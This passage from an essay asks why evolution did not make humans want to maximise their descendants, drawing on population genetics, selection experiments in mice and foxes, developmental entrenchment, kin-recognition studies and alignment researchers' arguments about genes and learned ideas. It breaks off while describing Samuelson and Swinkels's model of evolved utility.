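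These figures are for one pair of mutations specified in advance. If any of a thousand different pairs would do the job, the wait is about a thousand times shorter, and one might well turn up in time. Durrett and Schmidt also show that a single step is much easier. In a stretch of 1,000 letters, a new eight-letter attachment site takes only about 60,000 years to appear if seven matching letters are enough, because the stretch usually contains several near matches already. An exact match takes about 650 million years if the stretch has no near match to start from.

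To re-aim motivation at descendants, selection would have had to give the brain a way to recognise the idea of a surviving child or grandchild, whatever form that idea took in a given person, and a connection from the idea to the parts of the brain that make things rewarding. The brain would also have needed to weigh this reward against hunger and fear, or people would have ignored it. If none of this helps until all of it is present, Yudkowsky's estimate of millions of years looks fair, and may even be too low. But the benefits might come gradually. A slight extra pleasure at the thought of a living child could make a mother a little more careful, and a stronger pleasure could make her more careful still. Selection would then have kept each improvement, as in Wilf and Ewens's calculation, and 11,000 generations would look like plenty.

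Population genetics cannot show which of these two pictures is right, because that depends on how brains develop and represent ideas. Its formulas do rule out the simplest version of the view that evolution had too few generations, in which the necessary variants existed but spread too slowly.

### Fast evolution in mice, foxes and people

Some motives can change within a few dozen generations, so a shortage of time may not fully explain why humans did not evolve a wish to maximise their descendants. In the best-documented cases, selection altered an existing drive or piece of physiology rather than attaching motivation to a learned idea.

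In 1993 the biologist Theodore Garland began breeding house mice for voluntary running. His team divided a genetically varied laboratory stock into eight lines of ten families each. They gave every young mouse a wheel for six days and counted its revolutions on the last two. In four lines, they bred from the male and female in each family that had run the most, and in the other four they chose parents without regard to running. After ten generations, mice from the lines bred for running ran about 75% further per day than mice from the control lines. Their distance eventually levelled off at between two and a half and three times that of the controls, although the team kept breeding from the mice that ran the most.

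The mice responded quickly because they already differed in how much they liked running, and some of the difference was genetic, with a heritability of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A heritability of 0.2 means that if the chosen parents run 1,000 revolutions a day more than average, their offspring run about 200 more than average. Garland therefore did not have to wait for new mutations, and his selection was far stronger than a 1% advantage. He strengthened an existing drive, and the mice appear to differ in motivation as well as in fitness for exercise, since drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, affect running differently in the two kinds of line. The increase in running later reached a plateau. Selection on existing variation can produce a large change quickly and then stop, and further change may require new mutations.

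The Siberian fox experiment is older and better known. Dmitri Belyaev started it in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia, and Lyudmila Trut continued it after his death. An experimenter offered each cub food from the hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test as the cub grew up. The team bred only the tamest animals, typically 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They kept the foxes in cages and did not train them, so that differences in tameness would come mainly from genes. Foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people like dogs. They made up 18% of the cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after thirty to thirty-five.

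The tame foxes became less fearful, which is a change in the strength of a drive. They also began to show people the whining, licking and tail-wagging that foxes otherwise show one another, which looks like tying a drive to a new cue. Timing may explain part of this second change. Ordinary farm foxes begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks old, but the tame ones begin at nine weeks or later, so they have longer to get used to humans. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the founders came from stock that fur farmers had already bred in captivity for decades, so the experiment probably began with some of the tame variants in place. Still, thirty-five generations, which is less than a thousand years on the human timescale, were enough to turn an animal that avoids people into one that seeks them out.

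The third case is milk digestion in adult humans. In most people, as in other mammals, the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, becomes much less active after weaning. In Europeans who can drink milk as adults, a change to a single DNA letter, about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene, keeps the gene active. Herding peoples in East Africa and Arabia have different single-letter changes within about a hundred letters of the European one. People began dairying less than 10,000 years ago, yet in parts of northern Europe about three quarters of copies of this stretch of DNA now have the European change. If the variant went from one copy in 20,000 to three quarters of copies in 300 generations, its advantage must have averaged 3% to 4% a generation. Published estimates range from about 1% to 19%, and researchers still disagree about why milk helped so much.

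Lactase persistence changes how long the body makes an existing enzyme, without changing what people want. Any of several single-letter changes to DNA can produce it, and farming populations were large, so the mutations arose quickly. A learned custom also altered selection, since the variant was useful only once people kept animals and used their milk. The genetic change was still in the gut, and no new desire for milk had to evolve, since people already liked foods rich in fat and sugar.

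Tibetans adapted to altitude about as quickly. *Prioritizing natural-selection signals from the deep-sequencing genomic data suggests multi-variant adaptation* puts the start of selection at the split between Tibetans and Han Chinese, 9,000 to 15,000 years ago, which is 360 to 600 generations. Another possibility discussed in the paper is that one of the variants came from the Denisovans, an extinct group of hominins, and came under selection as soon as it entered the ancestral population, perhaps 60,000 years ago. A population that gets a variant by interbreeding does not have to wait for the mutation to arise. Humans could have acquired a wish to maximise descendants this way only if some other hominin had already evolved one.

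## The view that older drives were locked in by development

Almost all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. They have had well over 100 million years to change the number, and suitable mutations keep occurring, so lack of time cannot explain why it has stayed the same. Some human embryos grow ribs on the seventh neck vertebra, as if it belonged to the chest. The biologist Frietson Galis and colleagues found in 2006 that these ribs are far more common in foetuses and infants that die than in the general population. The ribs themselves do little harm, but the genes that set the number of neck vertebrae also affect other organs in the early embryo, so a change in the neck tends to come with serious defects elsewhere.

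On the lock-in view, selection kept the old drives and built on them because everything the brain added later came to rely on them. Hunger, fear and pain are hundreds of millions of years older than hominin reasoning, so those additions evolved in animals that already had these drives. Animals learn where to look for food because finding it relieves hunger, and they remember dangerous places because something there hurt or frightened them. A mutation that removed hunger, or replaced it with a wish for descendants, would disturb all of this learning at once, almost always for the worse.

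If this view is right, more generations would not help re-aim human drives at abstract goals. Selection would keep removing every mutant that lacked an older drive, while later traits came to depend on those drives even more.

### Generative entrenchment

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this kind of resistance generative entrenchment. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a network. Each point is a part, process or event, and arrows run from it to the points it affects. A point's entrenchment is how much of the network can be reached from it by following the arrows. One example network has an arrow to a gene that affects nothing else and another arrow that begins a path through six genes.

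In the simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on what changed. If each dependent part has a 90% chance of still working after the change, the chance that all of them still work is about 35% with ten parts and about 0.5% with fifty.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by modifying the biologist Stuart Kauffman's simulations. Kauffman had started with 100 identical networks of 20 genes and 20 connections, and each lost connection reduced fitness by the same 5%. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the good connections, and he concluded that selection could not preserve a detailed design in a large network. Wimsatt and Schank made the loss of a connection reduce fitness more if it had more genes downstream. Their networks also lost about half their connections, but almost all of the lost connections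 had few genes downstream.

They then simulated larger networks with 100 connections, where losing a connection reduced fitness by 2% to 6%, depending on the connection. Over 2,000 generations, the connections with a 5% or 6% effect became almost universal, while those with a 2% or 3% effect kept disappearing. So a small difference in importance can decide whether a part lasts. However, these networks began with the best possible design, so the simulations show selection protecting entrenched parts against damage, but not what happens when an entrenched part is poor and a better one exists.

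Entrenchment also has exceptions. Early stages of development vary a good deal among related amphibians and sea urchins, even though they should be the hardest to change because later stages depend on them. Wimsatt and Schank suggest that some organisms avoid entrenchment because their parts are fairly independent, or because they have duplicate parts that can take over from one another.

People born unable to feel pain offer a rough test of how entrenched one human drive is. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described children from northern Pakistan whose pain-sensing nerves lacked a working sodium channel. The children had injured their lips and tongues by biting them, and some had broken bones without noticing. One boy put knives through his arms for street audiences and died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. The children's intelligence was normal, but reasoning did not replace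 the missing drive. Their normal intelligence is also evidence against the strongest version of lock-in, which holds that losing a drive damages the rest of the mind. That evidence is limited, because the mutation cuts off input to the brain's pain circuits but leaves the circuits in place, a milder change than removing the drive altogether.

### Ely's model of accumulating patches

A kludge is a clumsy fix that makes up for a flaw without removing it. In *Kludged* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Ely built a mathematical model in which evolution can keep adding kludges forever without correcting the original flaw. *Political Kludges* (Kawai, Lang and Li, 2014) summarises his model, and the behavioural scientist Merle van den Akker (2021) quotes its rules from a 2007 draft.

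An organism in the model is a list of genes, each of which carries out one step of a computation. The setting of one of them, the master gene, determines which settings of the other genes suit the environment. In the best organism, the master gene fits the environment and every other gene fits the master gene. In a badly designed organism, the master gene has the wrong setting and the other genes have the settings that work best with it.

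In each period, the organism becomes more complex with probability *q*. When it does, it gains two steps with the best settings available, and its existing steps don't change. Otherwise the organism stays the same length, and each gene mutates with a fixed probability *μ*. Selection then compares variants by how well they do now, regardless of what they might lead to.

The two new steps are the patch. If the master gene is wrong, the best new steps compensate for it, which improves the organism. But those steps help only while the master gene stays wrong. Correcting that gene alone would now disrupt more steps than before, so a mutation that fixes the design has to change more genes at once.

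A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the fix may never come. Suppose a bad design is fixed only if every gene changes in the same generation, and each gene has a one in ten chance of changing. With three genes, this happens about once in 1,000 generations, so it is certain to happen eventually if the number of genes stays the same. But if the organism gains two genes every ten generations, the chance per generation falls to one in 100,000 with five genes and one in ten million with seven. The total chance of a fix over all future generations is therefore only about 1%.

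This is compatible with large mutations. An organism with 1,000 genes would typically have about 100 of them change in a single generation, and one with more genes would have more change. But a redesign would need nearly all the genes to change together. Even if half were enough, the chance would be only about seven in a million for an organism with 20 genes, and it would shrink exponentially as genes were added.

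Ely shows in the 2007 draft that if *μ* is below one sixth and *q* is above zero, there is a positive probability that the organism never escapes its bad design. That probability may be small, so the result shows that permanent lock-in is possible, but not that it is usual. The result also requires the organism to keep growing. Kawai and colleagues note that for any fixed length, a mutation that corrects the design will eventually occur, although for a long list of genes this could take longer than the Earth will last.

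### A patch that pays now and costs later

The argument might apply to feeding as follows, again with invented numbers. Animals that crave sweetness leave 90 surviving young on average, while animals whose feeding rule responds to the overall nutritional value of food would leave 100. At first, a single mutation that replaced the craving with this rule would spread.

But before that mutation occurs, the animals evolve a patch that dulls the taste of sugar after they have eaten a lot of it. This stops them from gorging on fruit, and they now leave 94 young. A second patch strengthens the craving when fruit is ripe, which raises the number to 96. Both patches would do harm under the better rule, because they would turn appetite up or down at the wrong times.

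| Patches present | Young left with the craving | Young left with the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 |
| One | 94 | 92 |
| Two | 96 | 84 |

With no patches, replacing the craving adds 10 young. With one patch, the same mutation loses 2 young and removing the patch first loses 4, so an animal gains only if both changes happen at once. With two patches, three changes have to happen together, and the gain falls to 4 young. Judging by the waiting times Durrett and Schmidt calculated for pairs of mutations, a human population would probably never make all three. Each patch was an improvement, so selection never favoured a worse animal.

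Governments seem to have a similar difficulty with laws. In the model of Kawai and colleagues, two rival parties take turns adding or deleting rules, and a party cannot delete rules it dislikes without losing others entangled with them. Suppose a party likes 60 of a code's rules and dislikes 40, a balance of 20 in its favour. Deleting ten rules removes six it likes and four it dislikes, which lowers the balance to 18. Adding ten rules it likes raises the balance to 30, so the party adds. In the model, simple codes stay simple, but complex ones can grow more complex without limit. Kawai and colleagues point out, however, that kludges would never persist under a single party, because it would reach its goal and then simplify the code. Natural selection involves no rival parties with opposite aims, so the comparison supports lock-in only if complexity keeps growing for some other reason, as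 it does in Ely's model.

### How planning takes its goals from drives

Lock-in matters for human motives mainly if planning depends on the drives. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied this dependence in rats. A rat can learn that pressing a lever produces food, and it will press less if the food loses its value, so the pressing is a simple case of acting towards a goal. They investigated how a change in hunger alters the value of that goal.

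*Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and let them all press again without delivering any food, so they had to rely on what they already knew about it. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Another group had eaten one of the new foods while hungry before the test, and these rats did change how much they pressed, in line with the food's new value.

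The same thing happens in the other direction. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry do not press less when full until they have eaten the food on a full stomach. Experimenters also trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution, and then made them thirsty. The rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports experiments in which mice were also given sugar again in a hungrier state, and traces the change in value to a part of the brain just above the eyes.

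Simpler learned reactions to a signal for food change as soon as hunger does. But a rat's planning system gives food a higher value only after the rat has eaten it while hungry and found it good. The rat then uses that value when it decides what to do.

A rat with no hunger and no thirst would therefore have no way to learn that food or water was worth working for, however well it could plan. This is good evidence that planning depends on the drives, at least in rodents. But the evidence concerns learning, and nobody has shown that removing a drive would disrupt the development of the planning system itself. The experiments also suggest that the planning system can use values from different sources. Rats can learn to work for pellets, starch or sugar solution, and the value they place on each changes after a few tastes. If evolution added a new source of reward, planning could presumably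 use it without redesign.

### Drives that have changed

Closely related species often differ in their drives, so lock-in cannot mean that drives never change. Prairie voles, which are small rodents, form lasting pairs after mating and raise their young together. Meadow voles, in the same genus, do not usually form pairs. When a male vole mates, his brain releases the hormone vasopressin. Male prairie voles have many receptors for it in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward, whereas male meadow voles have few.

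In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the receptor gene to this region in male meadow voles. They housed each male with a female and later let him choose between her and a stranger. Treated males spent much more time huddled against their partner than against the stranger, while untreated males showed no such preference. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor prevented the effect. Increasing the activity of one gene in one region had tied an existing reward to a new cue, the particular female the male had mated with, evidently without disrupting the rest of the brain.

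The natural difference between the species is more complicated. In 2006 Gerald Heckel and colleagues found that a stretch of DNA near the receptor gene, which researchers had thought might explain pair-bonding, was also present in many vole species that do not form pairs. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without working receptors for another hormone, oxytocin, still formed pairs. Oxytocin had seemed essential because drugs that block its receptor prevent bonding. The voles' ability to bond without the receptor looks like the redundancy that Wimsatt and Schank expect to reduce entrenchment, since an animal that doesn't need a part can lose or change it.

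Some lineages have lost a drive altogether. Cats are indifferent to sugar because one of the two genes needed to make the sweet receptor no longer works.

Defenders of lock-in can reasonably reply that both cases fit the rule that traits change easily when little else depends on them. Pair-bonding is a recent addition in voles, so little else can depend on it, and the change left hunger, fear and lust unchanged. The ancestors of cats were already living on meat, so a taste for sugar probably guided very little of what they did. No mammal seems to have lost hunger or fear, which we would expect if development had locked these drives in, but also if they were simply too useful to lose.

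### Adding a goal beside the old drives

A more serious objection is that hominins could have gained a wish for descendants without losing any older drive. A woman could keep her hunger, her fear and her attachment to her infant, and also want grandchildren. Entrenchment makes it harmful to change a part that many others depend on, but nothing yet depends on a newly added goal, so adding one should be among the least harmful changes to try. Mammals have added major drives before. Most fish and reptiles abandon their eggs, whereas a mother rat retrieves her pups and will work to reach them, and this attachment evolved long after hunger and fear did.

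One reply is that a new goal would interfere with the old ones, because they would all compete for control of the same body. A wish for descendants would make little difference if it never overrode hunger, fear or lust. If it often did, it would partly disable those drives at those moments and harm anything that relied on them. This is true, but it applies equally to every drive that animals already have. A thirsty animal may leave food to find water, and a mother may go hungry to guard her young. Brains have been settling such conflicts for a very long time, so adding another drive need not be a disaster.

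Ely's model suggests another reply. Selection favours additions that work well with what is already there, so the first to spread will be those that serve the existing drives. This plausibly explains why planning evolved as a way to get food and mates without adding goals of its own, and it means that the order in which drives and reasoning evolved matters. But a wish for surviving children would usually have agreed with attachment to infants, so it would have been the kind of addition the model favours. Everything in the model also depends on a single master gene, whereas animals have many drives, several of which evolved separately and at different times.

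The lock-in view is therefore a much better explanation of why people still get hungry than of why they did not also come to want descendants. To explain the latter, its defenders would need to show that a desire for descendants was harder to add than attachment to infants had been. They cannot show this by pointing to the age of the other drives, which were already old when attachment evolved. A more promising argument is that a mother can see, hear and smell her infant but has to learn what a descendant is.

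## The view that genes cannot aim a drive at a learned idea

Alex Turner, who studies how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, set out the general form of this argument in 2022. An inborn circuit can respond to a sight or a smell because the signal always arrives in the same place. Everyone's eyes send signals to the brain through the same type of retinal cell, and genes can guide other cells to connect to these as the brain grows. A circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward is therefore quite possible.

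An idea such as death or a descendant has no such fixed place. Turner thinks these ideas probably lie in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, whose fine wiring starts out more or less random and takes shape through learning. Two people who understand death would then hold the idea in different cells with different connections. Genes cannot include an instruction to connect reward to those cells, because nothing identifies them in advance. Turner concludes that the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and not otherwise. He says the same of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, and being swindled.

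He compares this to the problem of an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. She could reward the system according to how many trees it believes there are, but she would have to write that rule before training, when nothing in the network stands for a tree yet. (Gradient descent, the usual training method, does at least adjust the network that holds the idea, whereas natural selection changes only genes.)

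Genes might still be able to aim a drive at a learned idea if ideas form in predictable places relative to one another. For example, the area that receives signals from the eyes learns to detect edges, the areas next to it learn shapes, and the idea of a person might usually form at a certain distance from both. Turner answers that the cortex is organized very differently in people born blind, so a circuit wired to the usual spot would probably miss the idea of a person. Yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do. One reader objected that nobody knows how the layout of the brain relates to the ideas in it, so the idea of a person might have stayed within reach of such a circuit. That seems right to me, so the evidence from blindness is suggestive but not decisive.

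Turner argues that no genetic recipe, long or short, can specify a place in the brain that differs unpredictably from one person to the next. This argument does not depend on the genome being small. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 33,000 per letter, so genes cannot list the connections one by one, but a short recipe can still build a large structure.

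### How a thought can set off an inborn reaction

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns for insight into future AI, makes a similar argument but leaves more room for exceptions. He accepts that most people may store their idea of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre, but he doubts that they use the same neurons. The idea also varies between people. Small children have no idea of death, and some cultures might have two where others have one. He therefore finds it implausible that genes wire particular neurons in the temporal lobe to the circuits that produce fear. Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of death. If they do, he thinks it must arise indirectly, partly through learning.

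He explains how this could happen in a more recent essay, *Reward Function Design*, using a spider as an example. A big spider that you can see and one that you believe is somewhere in the room are both dangerous. Genes can build a detector for the spider in view, but not for the belief. If the brain's unpleasant signal came only from that detector, people would learn that unseen spiders are harmless, because nothing bad happens when they think of one. They could see a spider, close their eyes and feel better.

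People don't behave like this, and Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor sits between their thoughts and the inborn signal. Whenever the detector fires, the predictor learns which thoughts were active. Believing that a spider is nearby involves many of the same thoughts as seeing one, so the belief also leads the predictor to trigger a real unpleasant signal. The rest of the brain then learns to treat unseen spiders as bad. Byrnes thinks this is also why people can feel sympathy for a friend suffering far away, or a rush of pleasure on realising that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment.

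If he is right, thoughts about children could become rewarding in the same way. A mother's inborn response to her baby's face and smell would spread to the thought of the baby asleep next door, and later to the thought of him as a grown man in another village. But the reward would depend on how closely a thought resembled the original cues, not on whether it concerned a descendant. An adopted baby resembles those cues perfectly, while a future great-grandchild or a child whom a sperm donor will never meet hardly resembles them at all. This fits how people treat adoption and sperm banks much better than a wish for descendants would.

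### How people recognise their siblings

Kin recognition is a good test of the argument because relatedness matters a great deal to fitness, and people can't see it but can be told who their siblings are. If selection could easily tie motivation to learned ideas, we might expect people's feelings towards others to depend on whether they believe them to be siblings.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that these feelings must instead follow inborn cues. A child could not learn from experience which signals go along with relatedness, because she would already need to know who her relatives were. The first proposed cue is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which in ancestral settings almost always meant that the baby was your sibling. Younger siblings cannot use this cue to identify older ones, because they were not alive when their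 elders were babies. They have to rely on the second cue, the number of years they lived with the other child while growing up.

More than 600 people, mostly young adults, answered questions about their families and their feelings towards each sibling. Lieberman and colleagues measured altruism by asking 154 of them how many favours they had done for the sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to him or her. They measured sexual aversion by asking people how disgusting they would find sexual contact with the sibling. In a less direct test, people ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between an unnamed brother and sister.

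The researchers then calculated how well years of shared residence predicted each answer. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. A correlation of 0.41 means shared residence accounts for about 17% of the variation between people.

| Feeling that shared residence might predict | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
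| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had seen their mother with the sibling as a newborn were generous to that sibling and averse to incest however long the two had lived together. For people who had not seen this, generosity and aversion increased with years of living together and took about 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. Because altruism and sexual aversion followed the same pattern, Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness and uses it for both.

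The results are correlations, so they might reflect some other difference in families whose children live together for longer. Two checks make this less likely. Shared residence did not predict how generous people were in general. And opposition to sibling incest rose with the years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling, but not with a same-sex sibling. A difference between types of family should have shown up in both.

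Researchers disagree about whether early childhood or the total number of years spent living together matters more. In *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011), men who lacked the newborn cue felt a stronger aversion if the sister was within about three years of their own age, which suggests that early childhood matters more than later years. Lieberman and colleagues had found the total number of years a better predictor than the age at which living together began, but the two were so closely related in their sample that they could not fully separate them.

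### When cue and belief disagree

People know that their step-siblings and adoptive siblings are not blood relatives, but may have lived with them for years. Researchers can therefore test whether feelings toward these siblings follow that belief or cues such as shared residence. Among people with an older step or adoptive sibling, altruism toward the sibling rose with years of shared residence (a correlation of 0.38), as did men's disgust at the thought of sexual contact with the sibling (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that when beliefs conflict with the cues, people's feelings follow the cues.

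That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The correlations come from only 22 and 16 pairs of siblings. Both are statistically significant at the usual threshold in a one-tailed test, but neither is in a two-tailed test. They also show only that shared residence affects people who believe they are unrelated, so belief may have an effect too.

In the larger sample of people with older siblings, belief about kinship did predict altruism, but not sexual aversion. Shared residence predicted all three measures of sexual aversion after the researchers controlled for belief, and belief predicted none of them after they controlled for shared residence. For altruism, belief was the stronger predictor. Belief in closer kinship had a correlation of 0.29 with helping after controlling for shared residence, compared with 0.12 for shared residence after controlling for belief. *Sibling Relations in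 Patchwork Families*, a later study of families with step-siblings and half-siblings, finds that living together has more influence than genetic relatedness, but it also cites evidence that people are more willing to help someone they believe is kin.

So a learned idea, "she is my full sister", does seem to make people more generous. But genes need not have tied generosity to that idea. Parents and neighbours expect people to help their sisters, and they approve when people do. Belief is also hard to separate from relatedness, because in populations like this one people's reports about their kin are right in 95% to 98% of cases, and full siblings may look or smell more alike.

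What people are told about their siblings is an excellent guide to relatedness, so it is striking that their sexual aversion seems to be unaffected by it and to depend instead on shared residence and the newborn cue. Turner's argument predicts this. But the newborn cue itself depends on learning, because a child has to learn who its mother is before it can notice her caring for a baby. Inborn circuits must somehow use that learned knowledge, perhaps because the infant first learns to recognise its mother through feeding and touch. This counts against any version of the argument in which inborn circuits can use only raw sensations.

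### Ideas that change too fast

Genes might also fail to track a learned idea because the idea itself keeps changing. The best-known work on this concerns language. Some linguists had proposed that arbitrary rules of grammar, at first learned, gradually became inborn because children who learned them more easily did better. Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009) tested this proposal with simulations in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution*.

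Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, describes a model in which a feature of the language has two possible forms, A and B. Learners guess until they find the form their community uses, and faster learners have more offspring. A learner with a neutral gene guesses each form half the time and needs two tries on average. A learner whose gene favours A might guess A 80% of the time, so she needs 1.25 tries on average if the community uses A, but five if it uses B. She therefore learns faster than the neutral learner overall only if the community uses A more than 80% of the time.

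The gene that matched the language spread when the language stayed the same, but the neutral gene spread instead when the language switched forms even at a modest rate. Chater and colleagues conclude that genes did not adapt to arbitrary features of language, and that languages changed to suit the brains people already had. *The language faculty that wasn't* compares language with vision. The visual world has been fairly stable for the tens of millions of years over which primate vision developed, so selection had time to build specialised machinery for it, whereas language is perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 years old.

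Language might have changed slowly at first, which would have given genes time to adapt to it. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* describes simulations in which language starts out fixed and changes faster and faster over 2,000 generations. The genes matched the language while it was stable, but neutral genes became more common again as change sped up.

Other modellers have found that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the example above, a favourable gene saves 0.75 of a try when it is right and adds three tries when it is wrong. Bart de Boer and Bill Thompson removed this imbalance and found that moderate language change made little difference to whether specialised genes took over, across a wide range of conditions. Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018), in *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, simulated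 2,000 speakers for 10,000 generations, with genes and languages evolving together. The languages changed faster than the genes over short periods, but much of this change was fluctuation, and over long periods the genes kept up. But the languages in their model differ only in expressiveness, which is useful to speakers, so the model provides little evidence about arbitrary conventions.

Having children is not a moving idea in this sense. People have different words for it, and societies disagree about who counts as a descendant. Some trace descent only through men, and many treat an adopted child as equal to one by birth. But women have always borne babies, some of whom survived to have babies of their own, and any hominin who thought about children was thinking about the same things. The idea is therefore more like the visual world than like a rule of grammar, and the simulations give little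 reason to think that genes could not have tracked it. Turner's difficulty remains, because the idea's location in the brain varies from mother to daughter, however stable the idea is.

Smith describes another model that may fit the wish for children better. He, Thompson and Simon Kirby simulated learners whose genes gave them a slight leaning towards one form of a language. Even a very weak leaning led the whole population to settle on that form, because each generation learned from people who shared the leaning. Once everyone used that form, children learned it reliably whatever their genes, so selection did not strengthen the leaning. Similarly, a slight inborn fondness for children might help produce a culture that praises large families, after which people with a weak fondness would have nearly as many children as people with a strong one.

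### Miller's argument from heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope misunderstand how selection works. A genetic variant that builds a slightly different spine or retina spreads if that spine or retina works better, so genes never need to find the finished adaptation and read off its design. If genes had to locate what they build, Miller argues, evolution could not have produced a heart either.

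Pope replied that the claim concerns only the connections between inborn circuits and learned ideas, and I think this answers the objection. A mutation that alters the spine alters it in much the same way in the carrier's children, so selection can act on it. A mutation might also connect reward to the cells that hold a woman's idea of a descendant. Her daughter might inherit the mutation, but in the daughter's brain the same cells might hold the idea of a canoe. The benefit would not pass down with the gene, so selection could not build on it.

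Miller also points out that people's values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He argues that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and experience did the rest, genes' influence should fade with age. Pope guesses that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. Byrnes finds the rise with age unsurprising. A sheltered child whose inborn rewards make authoritarian politics appealing may not become an authoritarian, because she may never have come across the ideas. By middle age she has read more, met more people and moved around, so she has had many more chances to find the views that suit her.

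Heritability therefore cannot settle the question. Genes that made people a little more sensitive to approval or to infants would make many values heritable without encoding any of them. One of Byrnes's examples is liking the Charles River. Nobody has a gene for that, but genes that affect a person's sense of beauty may well influence whether he likes the river. Better evidence against Turner would be a gene that changed how people thought about one idea, such as power, and changed nothing else.

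### Indirect routes to an idea

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that words like "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complicated subject. He said someone else might describe what Turner called a roundabout method as specifying the idea directly. Turner defended the wording, and he had never claimed that genes have no influence on what people value. After talking to Ngo, he raised his estimate of the chance that genes gain access to several interesting kinds of thought from 4% to 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

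Turner's critics suggested several ways in which genes might favour an idea without specifying where in the brain it is. One relies on timing. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that moves near it, which is nearly always its mother. As it follows her, it learns to recognise her, and after that it follows only her. The crude inborn detector in effect selects the learned idea "my mother" because it is active when that idea forms. It can also select the wrong idea, as when a chick becomes attached to a human. Turner replied that imprinting works through the senses, so it does not show that genes can reach an abstract idea.

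Another suggestion is that the cortex learned partly by predicting what the much older systems for hunger, fear and mating would do, so ideas that matter for survival might come with bodily reactions attached. For example, imagining a dangerous man with a weapon can make the heart race. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract ideas.

The most ambitious proposal is that genes could identify a learned idea from a few examples instead of specifying its location in the brain. They might pick out whichever cells respond most strongly to a set of rough clues. For death, the clues might be that it follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to do anything. Turner answered that many of these clues are themselves learned ideas, so genes would have to locate them too. Another defender of his view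 added that children do not recoil from death as soon as they grasp it. Adults often have to explain that it is bad and is not just a long sleep. People may simply come to dislike death because it would put an end to everything else they want.

The proposal looks more promising for descendants than for death, because the senses could supply the examples, such as an infant at the breast, the same child at five, or a daughter holding her own baby. A predictor like the one Byrnes describes, trained on such cues, might come to respond to the general idea of one's children and grandchildren. Something like this evidently happens already, since a mother is overcome with grief when she hears that her grown son has died abroad. She has only been told of his death, but her learned idea of him moves her as strongly as any cue could.

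Genes therefore do not need to specify where an idea is stored in the brain to make it motivating, but an idea that becomes motivating this way stays closely tied to the cues it came from. People grieve for children they have held, but few think much about descendants five generations away. Selection could have widened the response, for example by making the predictor generalise more freely from children a person has held to children not yet born. Variants that did this would have spread only if their carriers left more surviving descendants than neighbours who simply loved the children they had.

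## The view that drives already served ancestral fitness well enough

A mutation that made people want great-grandchildren would have spread only if those people ended up with more of them. Some economists have argued that drives such as hunger and lust already provided most of the reproductive benefit that such a wish could bring. Economists describe a person as choosing whatever gives her the most utility, a number for how much she wants each outcome. If natural selection shaped utility, the obvious design would be a person who gets it only from descendants and treats food and sex as means to them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people are not like that.

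Their answer depends on what the person knows. If she understood exactly how her acts affect her reproduction, it would be best for her to want only descendants, and a taste for steak could only lead her to worse choices. If she misjudges those effects, liking certain acts can make up for the error. For example, an urge to nurse would have overruled the planner's false belief about first milk.

Selection might instead have improved people's beliefs, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection favours whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry. To build in knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those affect births, selection would have to find far more changes by trial and error. They estimate that a summary of today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands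 of pages and still guide people less well than their tastes do. People cannot learn it all for themselves either. For instance, many good years in a row do not rule out a famine in the next one.

### The model of Samuelson and Swinkels

In the model, a person decides once whether to accept or refuse an option, such as food that a rival is guarding. She succeeds with probability *p* if she accepts and *q* if she refuses, where success means something like surviving long enough to reproduce. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, since otherwise selection could reward the right act every time.

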